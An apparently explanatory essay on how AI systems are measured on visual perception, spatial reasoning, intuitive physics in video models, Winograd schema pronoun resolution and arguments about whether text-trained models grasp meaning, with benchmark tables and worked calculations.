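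Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. In one picture, a jagged speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". On every attempt, four leading models read this as "grito", Spanish for "shout", which is the word one would expect there. In another, a fox's head faces the viewer while its eyes look to the left, and all four models said each time that it was looking at the viewer. They also mistook a panda hidden in zigzag stripes for a cat, a tiger or a fox. Su and colleagues do not know how common each kind of mistake is.

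### What the 65.6% means

Removing the easy questions lowers the scores by an unknown amount. Su and colleagues do not state which models they used to identify these questions, how often a model had to answer a question correctly for it to be removed, or how many they removed. The ranking is also uncertain. If one of the eight tested models was also used for screening, its score fell the most, because the questions it was good at were removed.

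Roboflow's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on counting, reading text and locating objects give some idea of the size of the effect (Skalski, 2026, *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*). 钟 reports that the model got 73% of the counting questions right. On HumanSightBench it solved 10.7% of the counting questions, even with three attempts at each. The two tests use different pictures, so screening may not explain the whole gap.

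Some of the questions are also probably not easy for people. In one published example, the task is to count the rings that match a given colour, and the answer is 106. To finish within the 60-second limit, a person would have to find and count nearly two rings a second without marking any of them. The rules exclude questions that need "extensive manual counting", which arguably rules this one out. GPT-6 Astra's answers of 56, 78 and 121 are poor, but many adults would not get exactly 106 either.

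Su and colleagues tested eight models but no Claude or Gemini model, although Gemini led on BabyVision in January and Claude led among the five models in Moonshot's table in July. They also tested Kimi K2.6 rather than the newer K3. The best score of the eight was 65.6%, and an untested model may already do better.

In the other direction, the scoring rule, known as pass@3, flatters the models. Suppose every question were equally hard, a model had the same chance p of getting it right on each attempt, and the attempts were independent. The chance of failing all three would be (1 − p)³, so

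1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.656, which gives p ≈ 0.30.

A model that is right 30% of the time would then score 65.6%. By the same calculation, a score of 27.5% on counting corresponds to being right on about 10% of attempts.

These assumptions are surely too simple, since some questions are much harder than others. Even without them, the pass@3 score puts GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single attempt between 21.9% and 65.6%, because each solved question had between one and three correct answers out of three. If its answers rarely change from one attempt to the next, as with the fox and the speech bubble, its accuracy is closer to the top of that range. The people faced a stricter rule, because normally all three of them had to be right.

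### Zooming, cropping and drawing

Unlike the models, the people who checked HumanSightBench could also zoom in. With a harness, a model can do something similar by writing a short program that crops and enlarges part of the picture. The harness sends the result back as a new image, and the encoder uses all its patches on that part, so a detail that once shared a patch with its surroundings may now fill dozens.

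Developers publish some scores both with and without tools. In the table, the tool setting for Qwen is labelled "CI", presumably a code interpreter, and the tool for Kimi is Python. CharXiv consists of questions about charts in scientific papers. ZeroBench is a set of 100 visual questions written to be too hard for the leading models of early 2025, and a question counts as solved here if any of five attempts is right.

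| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 | Qwen |
| BabyVision | Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 | Qwen |
| CharXiv | Qwen3.8-27B | 83.7 | 90.2 | Qwen |
| CharXiv | Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.8 | 85.9 | Qwen |
| ZeroBench | Claude Fable 5 | 23 | 46 | Kimi |
| ZeroBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 35 | Kimi |

On BabyVision, tools close about 70% of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and the adults. They help Qwen3.7-Plus much less, though it starts from nearly the same score, so a model apparently has to learn to use them. On ZeroBench, tools double the scores, but more than half the questions remain unsolved.

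Inspecting an image more does not guarantee a better answer. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports a test of 161 tasks on scientific images. Every model could run code and inspect the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64% by answering 103 of the tasks correctly on all three runs. Models often went wrong even after inspecting an image at length. Some of these failures may be scientific rather than visual, since the tasks require a model to interpret what the image shows.

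Whether this kind of help should count depends on what the tool does. A model that crops a picture and looks again is doing much the same as a person who follows a tangled line with a finger or holds small print closer to their eyes. But a program can also do the visual task in the model's place. To count the 106 rings, a model could write code that selects every pixel of the right colour and counts the separate patches. That might well give the right answer, but the same method would be useless for counting cats in a photograph. A score "with Python" doesn't distinguish between these two uses of tools.

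## Judging space, motion and physical events

Unlike most still pictures, video raises the question of what happens next. A video of a room also tests whether a viewer can piece together a layout that no single frame shows. Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, how far apart they are and how they would look from somewhere else. Intuitive physics means everyday expectations about objects, for example that a ball still exists when it is out of sight, that it cannot pass through a wall, and that a box pushed too far over the edge of a table will fall.

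Babies have some intuitive physics, but calculating the path of a cannonball also takes physics learned at school. Language models are already very good at textbook physics. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% on undergraduate problems in mechanics and electromagnetism that can't be solved without reading a diagram. But a textbook problem states what to work out, and its diagram leaves out everything irrelevant, while the viewer of a filmed scene has to find what matters.

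### Finding the way around a filmed room

*Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about nearly 290 videos of real indoor scenes. One sample question, reprinted in *Annotations as Rollouts* (2026), is whether a cup is to the left of, to the right of or behind someone standing by the telephone and facing the bin. The telephone and the cup never appear in the same frame, so the viewer has to combine several views into something like a map. In 2024, people averaged about 79% on a sample of the questions, and the best model scored about 45% on the full set.

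*ReVSI* (2026) documents serious faults in VSI-Bench. The benchmark's answers came from 3D scans made for other purposes, which missed some objects clearly visible in the video and got the sizes of others wrong. A program that answered "2" to every counting question would have scored 62% on them. The scoring also treated every model as if it had seen the whole video, though many models receive only 16 to 64 frames, which may not show the object in question.

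The replacement, also called ReVSI, covers 381 scenes relabelled by hand and has a separate answer key for each number of frames. Numerical answers earn partial credit, equal to the share of ten limits on relative error, from 50% down to 5%, that they meet. If two objects are 4 metres apart and the model answers 3.1, the error is 0.9/4 = 22.5%. That is within six of the ten limits (50, 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25%), so the answer scores 0.6.

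In April 2026, the best model on ReVSI was Gemini 3 Pro, with 60.9. *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 had reached 84.2 by October. The table shows three of the seven kinds of question and the overall average.

| Model | Distance in metres | Direction from an imagined position | Route planning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.5 | 34.9 | 38.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 60.9 |
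| GPT-5.6 | 64.4 | 71.0 | 63.9 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| GPT-6 | 72.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with 3D tools | 88.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 90.5 |

On direction questions, GPT-5.2 scored barely higher than a program that always picks the most common answer, which would get 31.9%. GPT-6 made few mistakes on the same questions. The last row shows a system in which the model can run commands to rebuild the room in three dimensions, outline a named object, and report distances and directions in plain words. The model selects what to measure, but other software does the measuring, so the 90.5 is a score for the whole system.

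A good score doesn't prove that a model used the video. *ReVSI* removed every frame that showed a particular object and then asked how many of that object there were. The right answer was always zero, and people always gave it. GPT-5.2 got 74% of these questions right and Gemini 3 Pro 62%. Models with extra training in spatial reasoning did far worse. One of them, Cambrian-S-7B, got only 1.1% right, apparently because it had learned what rooms usually contain. Its overall score was 49.1 on ReVSI, compared with 67.5 on VSI-Bench.

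Other recent tests show larger gaps between models and people. On *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests predictions of how a spatial arrangement will change, people scored 87.2% and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports 87.8% for people and 61.0% for GPT-5.4 on different tasks, with the widest gap on questions about another viewpoint. The gaps are probably smaller for the newest models. GPT-5.4 scored 54.0 on ReVSI, 30 points below GPT-6. On MMSI-Bench, which uses several photographs of one scene, Gong and colleagues report 41.9% for GPT-5.4 and 71.0% for GPT-6.

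### Measuring surprise

Babies cannot answer questions about physics, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In a method called violation of expectation, a researcher shows a baby two events that are alike except that one is impossible, such as a box that stays up with almost nothing under it. Babies a few months old tend to look longer at the impossible event, which psychologists take as a sign that the babies expected something else.

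For a model that predicts video, prediction error takes the place of looking time. The model receives the start of a video and predicts the rest, and a program measures how far the prediction is from what the video really shows. Researchers call this error "surprise", though it is only a number. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, define the score for a pair of videos as

S = E(impossible) − E(possible),

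where E is the average prediction error. A positive S counts as a correct answer.

Much of this work uses V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture.) These models never draw a frame. They predict the vectors that an encoder would produce for the missing part of the video, and they learn to do so roughly like this:

1. Software cuts a video clip into small patches, each two frames long, and hides large regions of it.
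2. The encoder turns the visible patches into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the vectors of the hidden patches.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

If P is the predictor, E the encoder and E′ its slow copy, training minimises

|P(E(visible patches)) − E′(whole clip)|,

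summed over the hidden patches. An encoder that gave every patch the same vector would bring this to zero and learn nothing, and the slow copy helps to prevent that. The advantage of predicting vectors is that the encoder can leave out details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact ripples on a pond. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the developers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video.

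### A ball that fails to reappear

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen from the left and never comes out on the right. A model that has learned that hidden objects persist should predict vectors for a ball at the right-hand edge of the screen. The video shows bare floor there, so its prediction error should rise.

But bare floor is much easier to predict than a moving ball, which can hide the effect of a broken expectation. In a made-up example, every scene has a prediction error of 0.10, a ball coming out adds 0.20 because its motion is hard to predict exactly, and a broken expectation adds 0.16. To separate the two effects, researchers can use four videos that combine two beginnings with two endings.

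| Beginning | Ending | Possible? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls in | Ball comes out | Yes | 0.30 |
| Ball rolls in | Nothing comes out | No | 0.26 |
| Nothing rolls in | Nothing comes out | Yes | 0.10 |
| Nothing rolls in | Ball comes out | No | 0.46 |

For the first pair, S = 0.26 − 0.30 = −0.04, so the model fails even though it expected the ball. For the second pair, S = 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36. The average is 0.16. Each ending occurs once in a possible video and once in an impossible one, so averaging cancels the effect of the endings and leaves only that of the broken expectation.

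Xu and Cai found what may be a real case of this. In one pair of videos, three V-JEPA models had larger errors for the possible event exactly where the two videos differed. They suspect that the object's motion caused the larger errors but have not tested this.

The model also has to remember the ball. If it processes 16 frames at a time, at eight frames a second, it covers only two seconds, so it has no record of a ball that rolled in earlier and no basis for predicting that it will come out. Using fewer frames per second covers more time but makes the motion jumpy. The ball's timing is also uncertain. *VJEPA* (2026) points out that V-JEPA makes a single prediction rather than a range, so a ball that comes out slightly early or late causes some error even when nothing impossible has happened.

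Averaging the error over the whole picture can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai compared the average error with the error at the place and time of the violation, using a small V-JEPA model they had trained on video from cameras worn by young children. At an early stage of training, the average gave the right answer for 66 of 150 pairs, which is worse than guessing. In 19 of those 66, the error at the violation itself gave the wrong answer, so the right answer came from some other part of the picture.

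### IntPhys 2

Meta's IntPhys benchmark uses sets of four videos for this reason. Its successor, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), has 1,416 videos with realistic scenery, and the camera moves in many of them. The videos test four expectations: that objects persist, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through each other. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path and should bounce off a brick. The video is impossible if the ball carries straight on, which it should do only when there is no brick.

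Bordes and colleagues keep the answers secret for 344 of the videos. Three people rated how plausible each video was, and the majority rating counted. Language models had to say whether the events were plausible, while the predictive models got a surprise score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | IntPhys 2, secret answers (%) | Original IntPhys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4 | – |
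| V-JEPA 2 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.2 | – |
| Cosmos-4B | 48.8 | 85.4 |

V-JEPA was almost perfect on the original IntPhys test, where simple shapes move in plain scenes, but close to chance on IntPhys 2, which uses realistic scenes. Memory may be part of the problem, because objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Language models have since improved greatly at related tasks, so their scores here are a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

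### Physics in generated video

Video generators can now produce clips that look real, and some developers promote them as simulators of the physical world. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test of whether the physics in generated video is right. It uses footage of 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed twice from each of three angles. A typical generator receives one frame and a description of the set-up and continues the video for five seconds.

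A program then compares the result with the real film. Its main measure is overlap, the area that changes in both films divided by the area that changes in either. If a falling ball changes 1,000 pixels in each film and 500 of these are the same, the overlap is 500/1,500, or about 0.33. Two real takes of an experiment also differ a little, so the program divides this figure by the overlap between the takes. If that is 0.8, the adjusted figure is about 0.42. The full score also depends on when and how strongly the picture changes and how closely the pixels match.

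In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 test videos and found unclear descriptions for 69 and irrelevant visual changes in 59. After their corrections, Grok Imagine Video scored 34.8, HunyuanVideo 1.5 33.4, Wan 2.2 32.2, Cosmos3-Nano 29.1, Sora 2 26.5 and P-Video 25.3. A score of 100 would mean the generated video was as close to the real one as a second take of the same event.

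These scores depend on more than a model's knowledge of physics. A video loses points if the camera moves, or if a ball bounces in a believable direction but the real one went elsewhere. With the original descriptions, Sora 2's score fell from 41.1 in October 2025 to 16.7 in April 2026, which is unlikely to reflect an equal loss in its knowledge of physics. Clearer instructions then raised the score to 27.3, largely by keeping the camera still.

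*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipTest, a benchmark that avoids most of this by looking only at the outcome. It has 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube sits at the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 cm inside the edge in the first picture, so it stays, and 2.9 cm past the edge in the second, so it falls. The model being tested makes a video from each picture, and two language models judge what happens in it. A pair is solved only if both videos show the right outcome, so guessing would solve 25% of pairs.

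The best of 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of the pairs. No model solved more than 5.3% of the half that came from a physics simulator. The models did worse than guessing because they usually showed the same outcome in both videos. Six of the 11 made the cube fall in both videos, and none got that pair right.

Luo and colleagues count a pair as wrong if a video is unclear or the judges disagree, but this rule does not explain the result. Without those pairs, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 would have solved 47 of 137 real-world pairs (34%) and 8 of 112 simulated ones (7%).

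Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model that answered in words, solved 87.3% of the real-world pairs, against 31.3% for the best video model. It solved 93.3% when it could also write code to measure the picture. The answer was therefore visible in the pictures, but the video models failed to use it. They could often draw the right outcome when the instructions stated it. Adding the outcome to the instructions raised Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's score from 18.3% to 73.7%.

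FlipTest covers mostly rigid objects and situations that depend on a single factor. Most of its 300 "real-world" pictures are edited photographs or synthetic images, and only 59 come from footage with a recorded outcome.

### The dispute over world models

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that a machine needs a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions. He thinks text describes too little of the physical world for a system to learn such a model by predicting words. He also thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that don't matter, and he proposed JEPA as the alternative. Others argue that large models learn much of how the physical world behaves anyway as developers train them on more data, including pictures and video.

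The 2026 results partly support both sides. FlipTest supports LeCun's criticism of pixel prediction, and model size made little difference there. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano solved 10.7% of the pairs and the larger Cosmos3-Super 13.7%. But Gemini 4 Argon's 87.3% is strong evidence against the idea that systems built around a language model cannot judge simple physical events. The rise from 60.9 to 84.2 on ReVSI within about six months is similar evidence that they can judge space. Defenders of LeCun's view can correctly reply that these models learned from images as well as text, but that means his objection to learning from text alone no longer applies to the leading models.

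FlipTest included no V-JEPA models, so its results are not evidence that predicting vectors would work better. Other recent evidence is mixed. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a later JEPA model made larger prediction errors when an object suddenly jumped to a new place. But all four V-JEPA models that Xu and Cai tested scored below 50% on whether a moving object keeps its direction.

The best evidence for JEPA comes from robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version that, after only 62 hours of robot video, could control a robot arm in places it had not been trained for. The model predicts the vectors that would result from different movements, and the robot makes the movement that it predicts will bring it closest to a picture of the goal. The tasks were simple, mostly picking up and moving objects, but the predictions had to be accurate enough to guide the arm.

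Much of the disagreement is about what a world model has to do. If it only has to predict the right outcome, the leading vision-language models have a fairly good one for simple scenes. Controlling a robot takes more, because the system has to compare many possible movements quickly, without being given a choice of answers such as "fall" or "stay". Gemini 4 Argon also still makes mistakes in close cases, and its direct answers were right only 38% of the time on the FlipTest pictures nearest the tipping point.

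Luo and colleagues suggest having a language model measure the scene, a physics simulator calculate what happens and a video model draw it. They tried the first two steps. The simulation took about ten minutes per picture, which is far too slow for a robot. It changed only 4 of 761 answers, because the language model could almost always predict what would happen once it had measured the picture.

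## Working out what a pronoun refers to

Knowing how objects behave also matters for reading. Consider these two sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence, "it" means the trophy, and in the second, the suitcase. Most people see this at once, without noticing that the pronoun could refer to either. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers seem to rely on a fact about the world, namely that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. Bar-Hillel's translating computer needed much the same fact to choose the right meaning of "pen".

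A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences that differ in one word. Each sentence mentions two parties and has a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either, and changing the word changes which one it refers to. In Winograd's 1972 example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes "they" from the councillors to the demonstrators. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and asks a question such as "Who feared violence?"

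### A replacement for the Turing test

Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed the test in 2011. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, which he wrote with Davis and Morgenstern the following year, set out their objections to the Turing test. To pass as a person, a machine has to lie when a judge asks how tall it is. It can also easily avoid questions in conversation. In the Loebner competition, a short version of the Turing test, judges had five minutes with each contestant, and the winning programs filled much of the time with prepared jokes and small talk. Two judges could also disagree about the result of the same conversation.

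A Winograd schema avoids these problems because the machine doesn't have to pretend to be anyone, and grading its choice between two answers takes no expertise. CAPTCHAs have the same advantages, but Levesque and colleagues thought that reading distorted characters was too narrow a skill to show thinking.

The special word keeps programs from scoring well by using tricks. A program that always picks the party mentioned last will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it will average 50%. The same goes for a program that relies on any other cue unaffected by the special word.

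However, the special word can give the answer away. Levesque and colleagues rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills can't be pregnant. They also rejected a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The sentence is acceptable with a delivery truck instead of the racecar. They wanted schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably find the answer.

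Such sentences proved hard to write. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the early ones at about three an hour. English conventions about pronouns can override common sense. If someone writes that Barbara has two sons but Ann has no children, and then adds "Her children are in elementary school", readers take "her" to mean Ann and are confused. The published collection has 150 schemas, and most researchers use a standard set of 273 sentences from it. In three studies, people scored 86.5%, 92% and 96.5% on these sentences.

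### From 58% to 90%

The only formal contest took place in July 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that it offered $25,000 for a system that scored at least 90% in each of two rounds. The first round had 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly in passages from existing books and articles. Such passages are easier to collect than schemas. In one, a donkey wished that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did".

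Four teams entered six systems. The best score was 35 of the 60 questions (58%), after the organisers corrected some punctuation in the input files. Before the correction, the best score was 29. Nobody qualified for the second round, which would have used real schemas, so it never took place.

Language models soon did better. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compared the probabilities that a language model gave to the results. In the version that worked best, the score for a candidate c is

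score(c) = Σ log P(word | all earlier words, with c in place of the pronoun),

summed over the words that come after c. For the trophy sentence, this compares the probability of "is too big" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". The method scores the same words in both cases, so a candidate gains nothing from being a common word.

The table shows scores on the 273 sentences, as collected by Kocijan and colleagues.

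| Year | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and web searches | 57.1 |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7 |
| 2019 | BERT, with further training on pronouns | 72.5 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with further training on WinoGrande | 90.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no further training | 88.3 |

The sentences had been online for years, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that one large public collection of training text contains 58% of them. But memorization is unlikely to explain the whole rise. A related benchmark, WNLI, took its test questions from previously unpublished schemas. In June 2019 a RoBERTa system scored 89% on it, compared with 96% for people and about 65% for always giving the more common answer.

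### WinoGrande

The schemas may also have contained patterns their writers had not noticed. To reduce this risk, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built a much larger test, *WinoGrande*, and filtered it by machine. They paid people online to write pairs of sentences, with a blank where the pronoun would be. Each pair had to use a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, which kept writers from returning to the same topics. Three other people checked each sentence, and 53,000 of about 77,000 passed.

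The filtering algorithm, AfLite, removes items that a very simple program can answer. It works like this:

1. Train the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items, then discard those items.
2. Use the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 items into a vector.
3. Choose 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier on their vectors. This is a program that multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results to predict whether the first or the second option is correct.
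4. Test the classifier on the items it was not trained on.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 64 classifiers, each trained on a different random sample. An item's score is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
6. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 75%, and start again from step 3. Stop when fewer than 500 items qualify.

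In the first round, a typical item is left out of the training sample for about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 40 of those 50 predict its answer correctly, the item scores 80% and may be removed.

In one of the removed items, a monkey loved to play with some balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can match the positive word "exciting" with the positive word "loved" and pick the balls, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. In one of the remaining items, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Neither name is associated with "less time", so the reader has to compare the two wake-up times to work out who "he" is.

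The filter left 12,282 items, including 1,767 for the final test. Sakaguchi and colleagues added most of the removed items to the training set, which is why WinoGrande is usually described as having about 44,000 items. On the final test, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa 79.1%.

RoBERTa's score depended heavily on the number of training items, rising from 58.6% with 640 to 79.1% with about 41,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the models of the day would need more than 118,000 to match people. Developers instead trained a larger model on WinoGrande and several other common-sense benchmarks, and by 2021 it had reached 91.3%.

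The filtering also did some damage because it often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered items have no partner, so the special word no longer protects them against one-sided cues. Other items are faulty. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because something was "square", so the answer is already in the sentence. Gevers and colleagues found 82 unsuitable items (6.5%) among the 1,267 in the validation set, which is the set that most researchers report. A score much above the human 94% therefore might not mean very much.

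### What the designers conceded

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to design the challenge, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with three others, including Vid Kocijan, who had built the system that scored 72.5%. The paper concedes that machines have largely overcome the challenge in its original form. It says the challenge met two of its three aims, because the questions were easy for people and easy to mark, but failed as a test of common sense.

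Their main reason is that the designers had assumed a machine would have to solve the problem the way people seem to. People use what they know about trophies and suitcases, but a model trained on enormous amounts of text may find the answer from patterns in language. It may also be unable to use what it has learned for anything else. Knowing that big things don't fit in small containers also helps with loading a van or following a film of someone packing, but a system that interprets the pronoun correctly may not be able to apply that knowledge to those tasks.

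The schemas also cover very little of common sense. Only one involves what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any draw on practical crafts such as knitting. They leave out pronouns that refer to something never named, as in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home".

Others had predicted much of this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "clever tricks" for one narrow problem and do nothing for language understanding in general. Two years later, Charles Ortiz and other researchers suggested that systems should have to explain their answers. The designers decided against this because they had no clear way to grade an explanation. In later tests, systems that could solve schemas often failed even to pick the right explanation from a list.

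That last result is now old, and current language models write plausible explanations on request. The point about coverage has held up better, because it depends on what is in the test, not on which systems are tested.

### Did the models think?

The result leaves a puzzle, which can be put in three steps:

1. The designers offered Winograd schemas as problems that take thought to solve.
2. Language models now solve them about as well as people do.
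3. So either the models think, in the sense the designers had in mind, or the schemas never required it.

The first answer is based on what the designers meant. Levesque and colleagues informally described thinking as using background knowledge that the sentence doesn't express. They considered claiming that any system that passed would be thinking in the full sense, but claimed only that it would be doing something "we would say shows thinking in people". They left the choice of method open, and wrote that if statistical approaches worked better, "so be it". By that standard the models passed, but Levesque and colleagues added that a system using statistics alone, without knowledge of the world, would go against the spirit of the test.

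Simple word association can't account for the scores. Researchers who checked the 273 sentences found 37 that word association could solve, such as one in which a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would average about 57%. To score 90%, a system has to solve at least 88% of those 236. Bennett's *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1* concludes that solving even the most famous schema requires detailed common-sense knowledge and special methods of inference. This supports the first answer only if the schema can't be solved any other way, which an analysis of the sentence can't establish.

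Some evidence also suggests that what the models learned was not limited to pronouns. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa scored 84.4% on COPA, a benchmark it had not trained on, where guessing would score 50%. COPA has questions about causes and effects, such as whether a man fell unconscious because an attacker hit him on the head or because the attacker took his wallet. Sakaguchi and colleagues warn that the two benchmarks may share hidden patterns. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the model could use its knowledge for only one task.

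Browning and LeCun (2023) argue in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge* that choosing the right referent shows competence in language, and that it seemed to test common sense only under an older theory of how people understand sentences. If so, solving Winograd schemas never required the kind of thought their designers had in mind.

One way to test this is to reword the sentence, since a system that knows why the trophy doesn't fit should still get the answer right. Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande's validation items so that the blank came last, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___". Every model they tested did worse. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 original schemas. Memorisation of test items explained little of the drop on WinoGrande.

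But the scoring changed along with the wording. With the blank at the end, there are no later words to compare, so Gevers and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers. This favors common words and short names, regardless of the sentence's meaning. They think the new method measures the ability better, but it could have caused part of the drop. Their setup may also have underrated some models on the original items. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on them, while Google reports 83.7%.

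*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) also finds that language models do well on standard tests of this kind but often fail when the context changes slightly. Porada tested models such as RoBERTa and Llama 3.1, and Gevers and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so neither result is good evidence about the leading models of December 2026. The developers of those models seldom report scores on these tests.

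Both answers to the puzzle seem partly right. The models must have learned something about sizes and containers to do so well on pairs that differ by one word. That meets the designers' informal description of thinking. But the designers also expected a system that could solve a hundred or so schemas to know a great deal that the schemas never mention, and the test could not show whether it did.

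## Understanding stories, speakers and other minds

A Winograd schema tests one pronoun, but understanding language involves much more. Suppose a woman in a story comes home soaked and tells her brother, "Lovely weather." Taken literally, the sentence means that the weather is pleasant. She means that it is awful and that he is to blame, because a few pages earlier he told her to leave her umbrella at home. Researchers have built tests of how well systems understand sentences, whole texts, and the minds of speakers and characters. There is also a well-known argument that a system trained only on text cannot understand language at any of these levels.

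### The octopus argument

In their 2020 paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people on separate desert islands who message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself, and its small talk is good enough to fool her. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

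The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model learns only from form, that is, from sequences of words.
3. Sequences of words do not reveal what lies outside them.
4. So a language model has no way to learn meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role theory, and that a model can learn many of these relations from text. They object mainly to the idea that words get their meaning from things in the world. "Justice" picks out no object, and people can think about an accordion the size of an aphid although none exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on concepts such as payment and delivery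 rather than on what stamps look like. A glass stamp, or one bigger than a house, would still be a stamp if people paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

One objection is that such a web of relations might not be about anything. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus could not pick out a coconut. But someone who knows no chemistry could not pick out water by its formula either, and still knows a good deal about what "water" means. They also cite evidence that a model trained on text arranges colour words much as people arrange colours, and that models need only a few examples to match such an arrangement to the actual colours. This evidence also counts against step 3, because it means text contains a lot of information about how things outside it are related.

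Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that reference matters but deny that each speaker needs contact with the thing referred to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with the mathematician Peano. People who never met him can refer to him because their community's use of the name goes back to him. A language model learns its words from the same community, so its words may refer to the same things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that text is already interpreted, because people wrote it while dealing with the world.

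Step 2 is no longer true of the leading models, because developers also train them on images, let them run programs and learn from the results, and reward the answers that people prefer. Those preferences carry some information about what people meant by their requests, which text was supposed to leave out. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) pointed out that the argument justifies no strong prediction about models trained on images as well as text. An octopus with a camera could at least recognise a coconut, and the objection that photographs are only more data would need a separate argument.

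The bear example is also less convincing now. Bender and Koller put the islander's question about fending off a bear with sticks to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, so it may have failed more because it had read so little than because it learned only from text.

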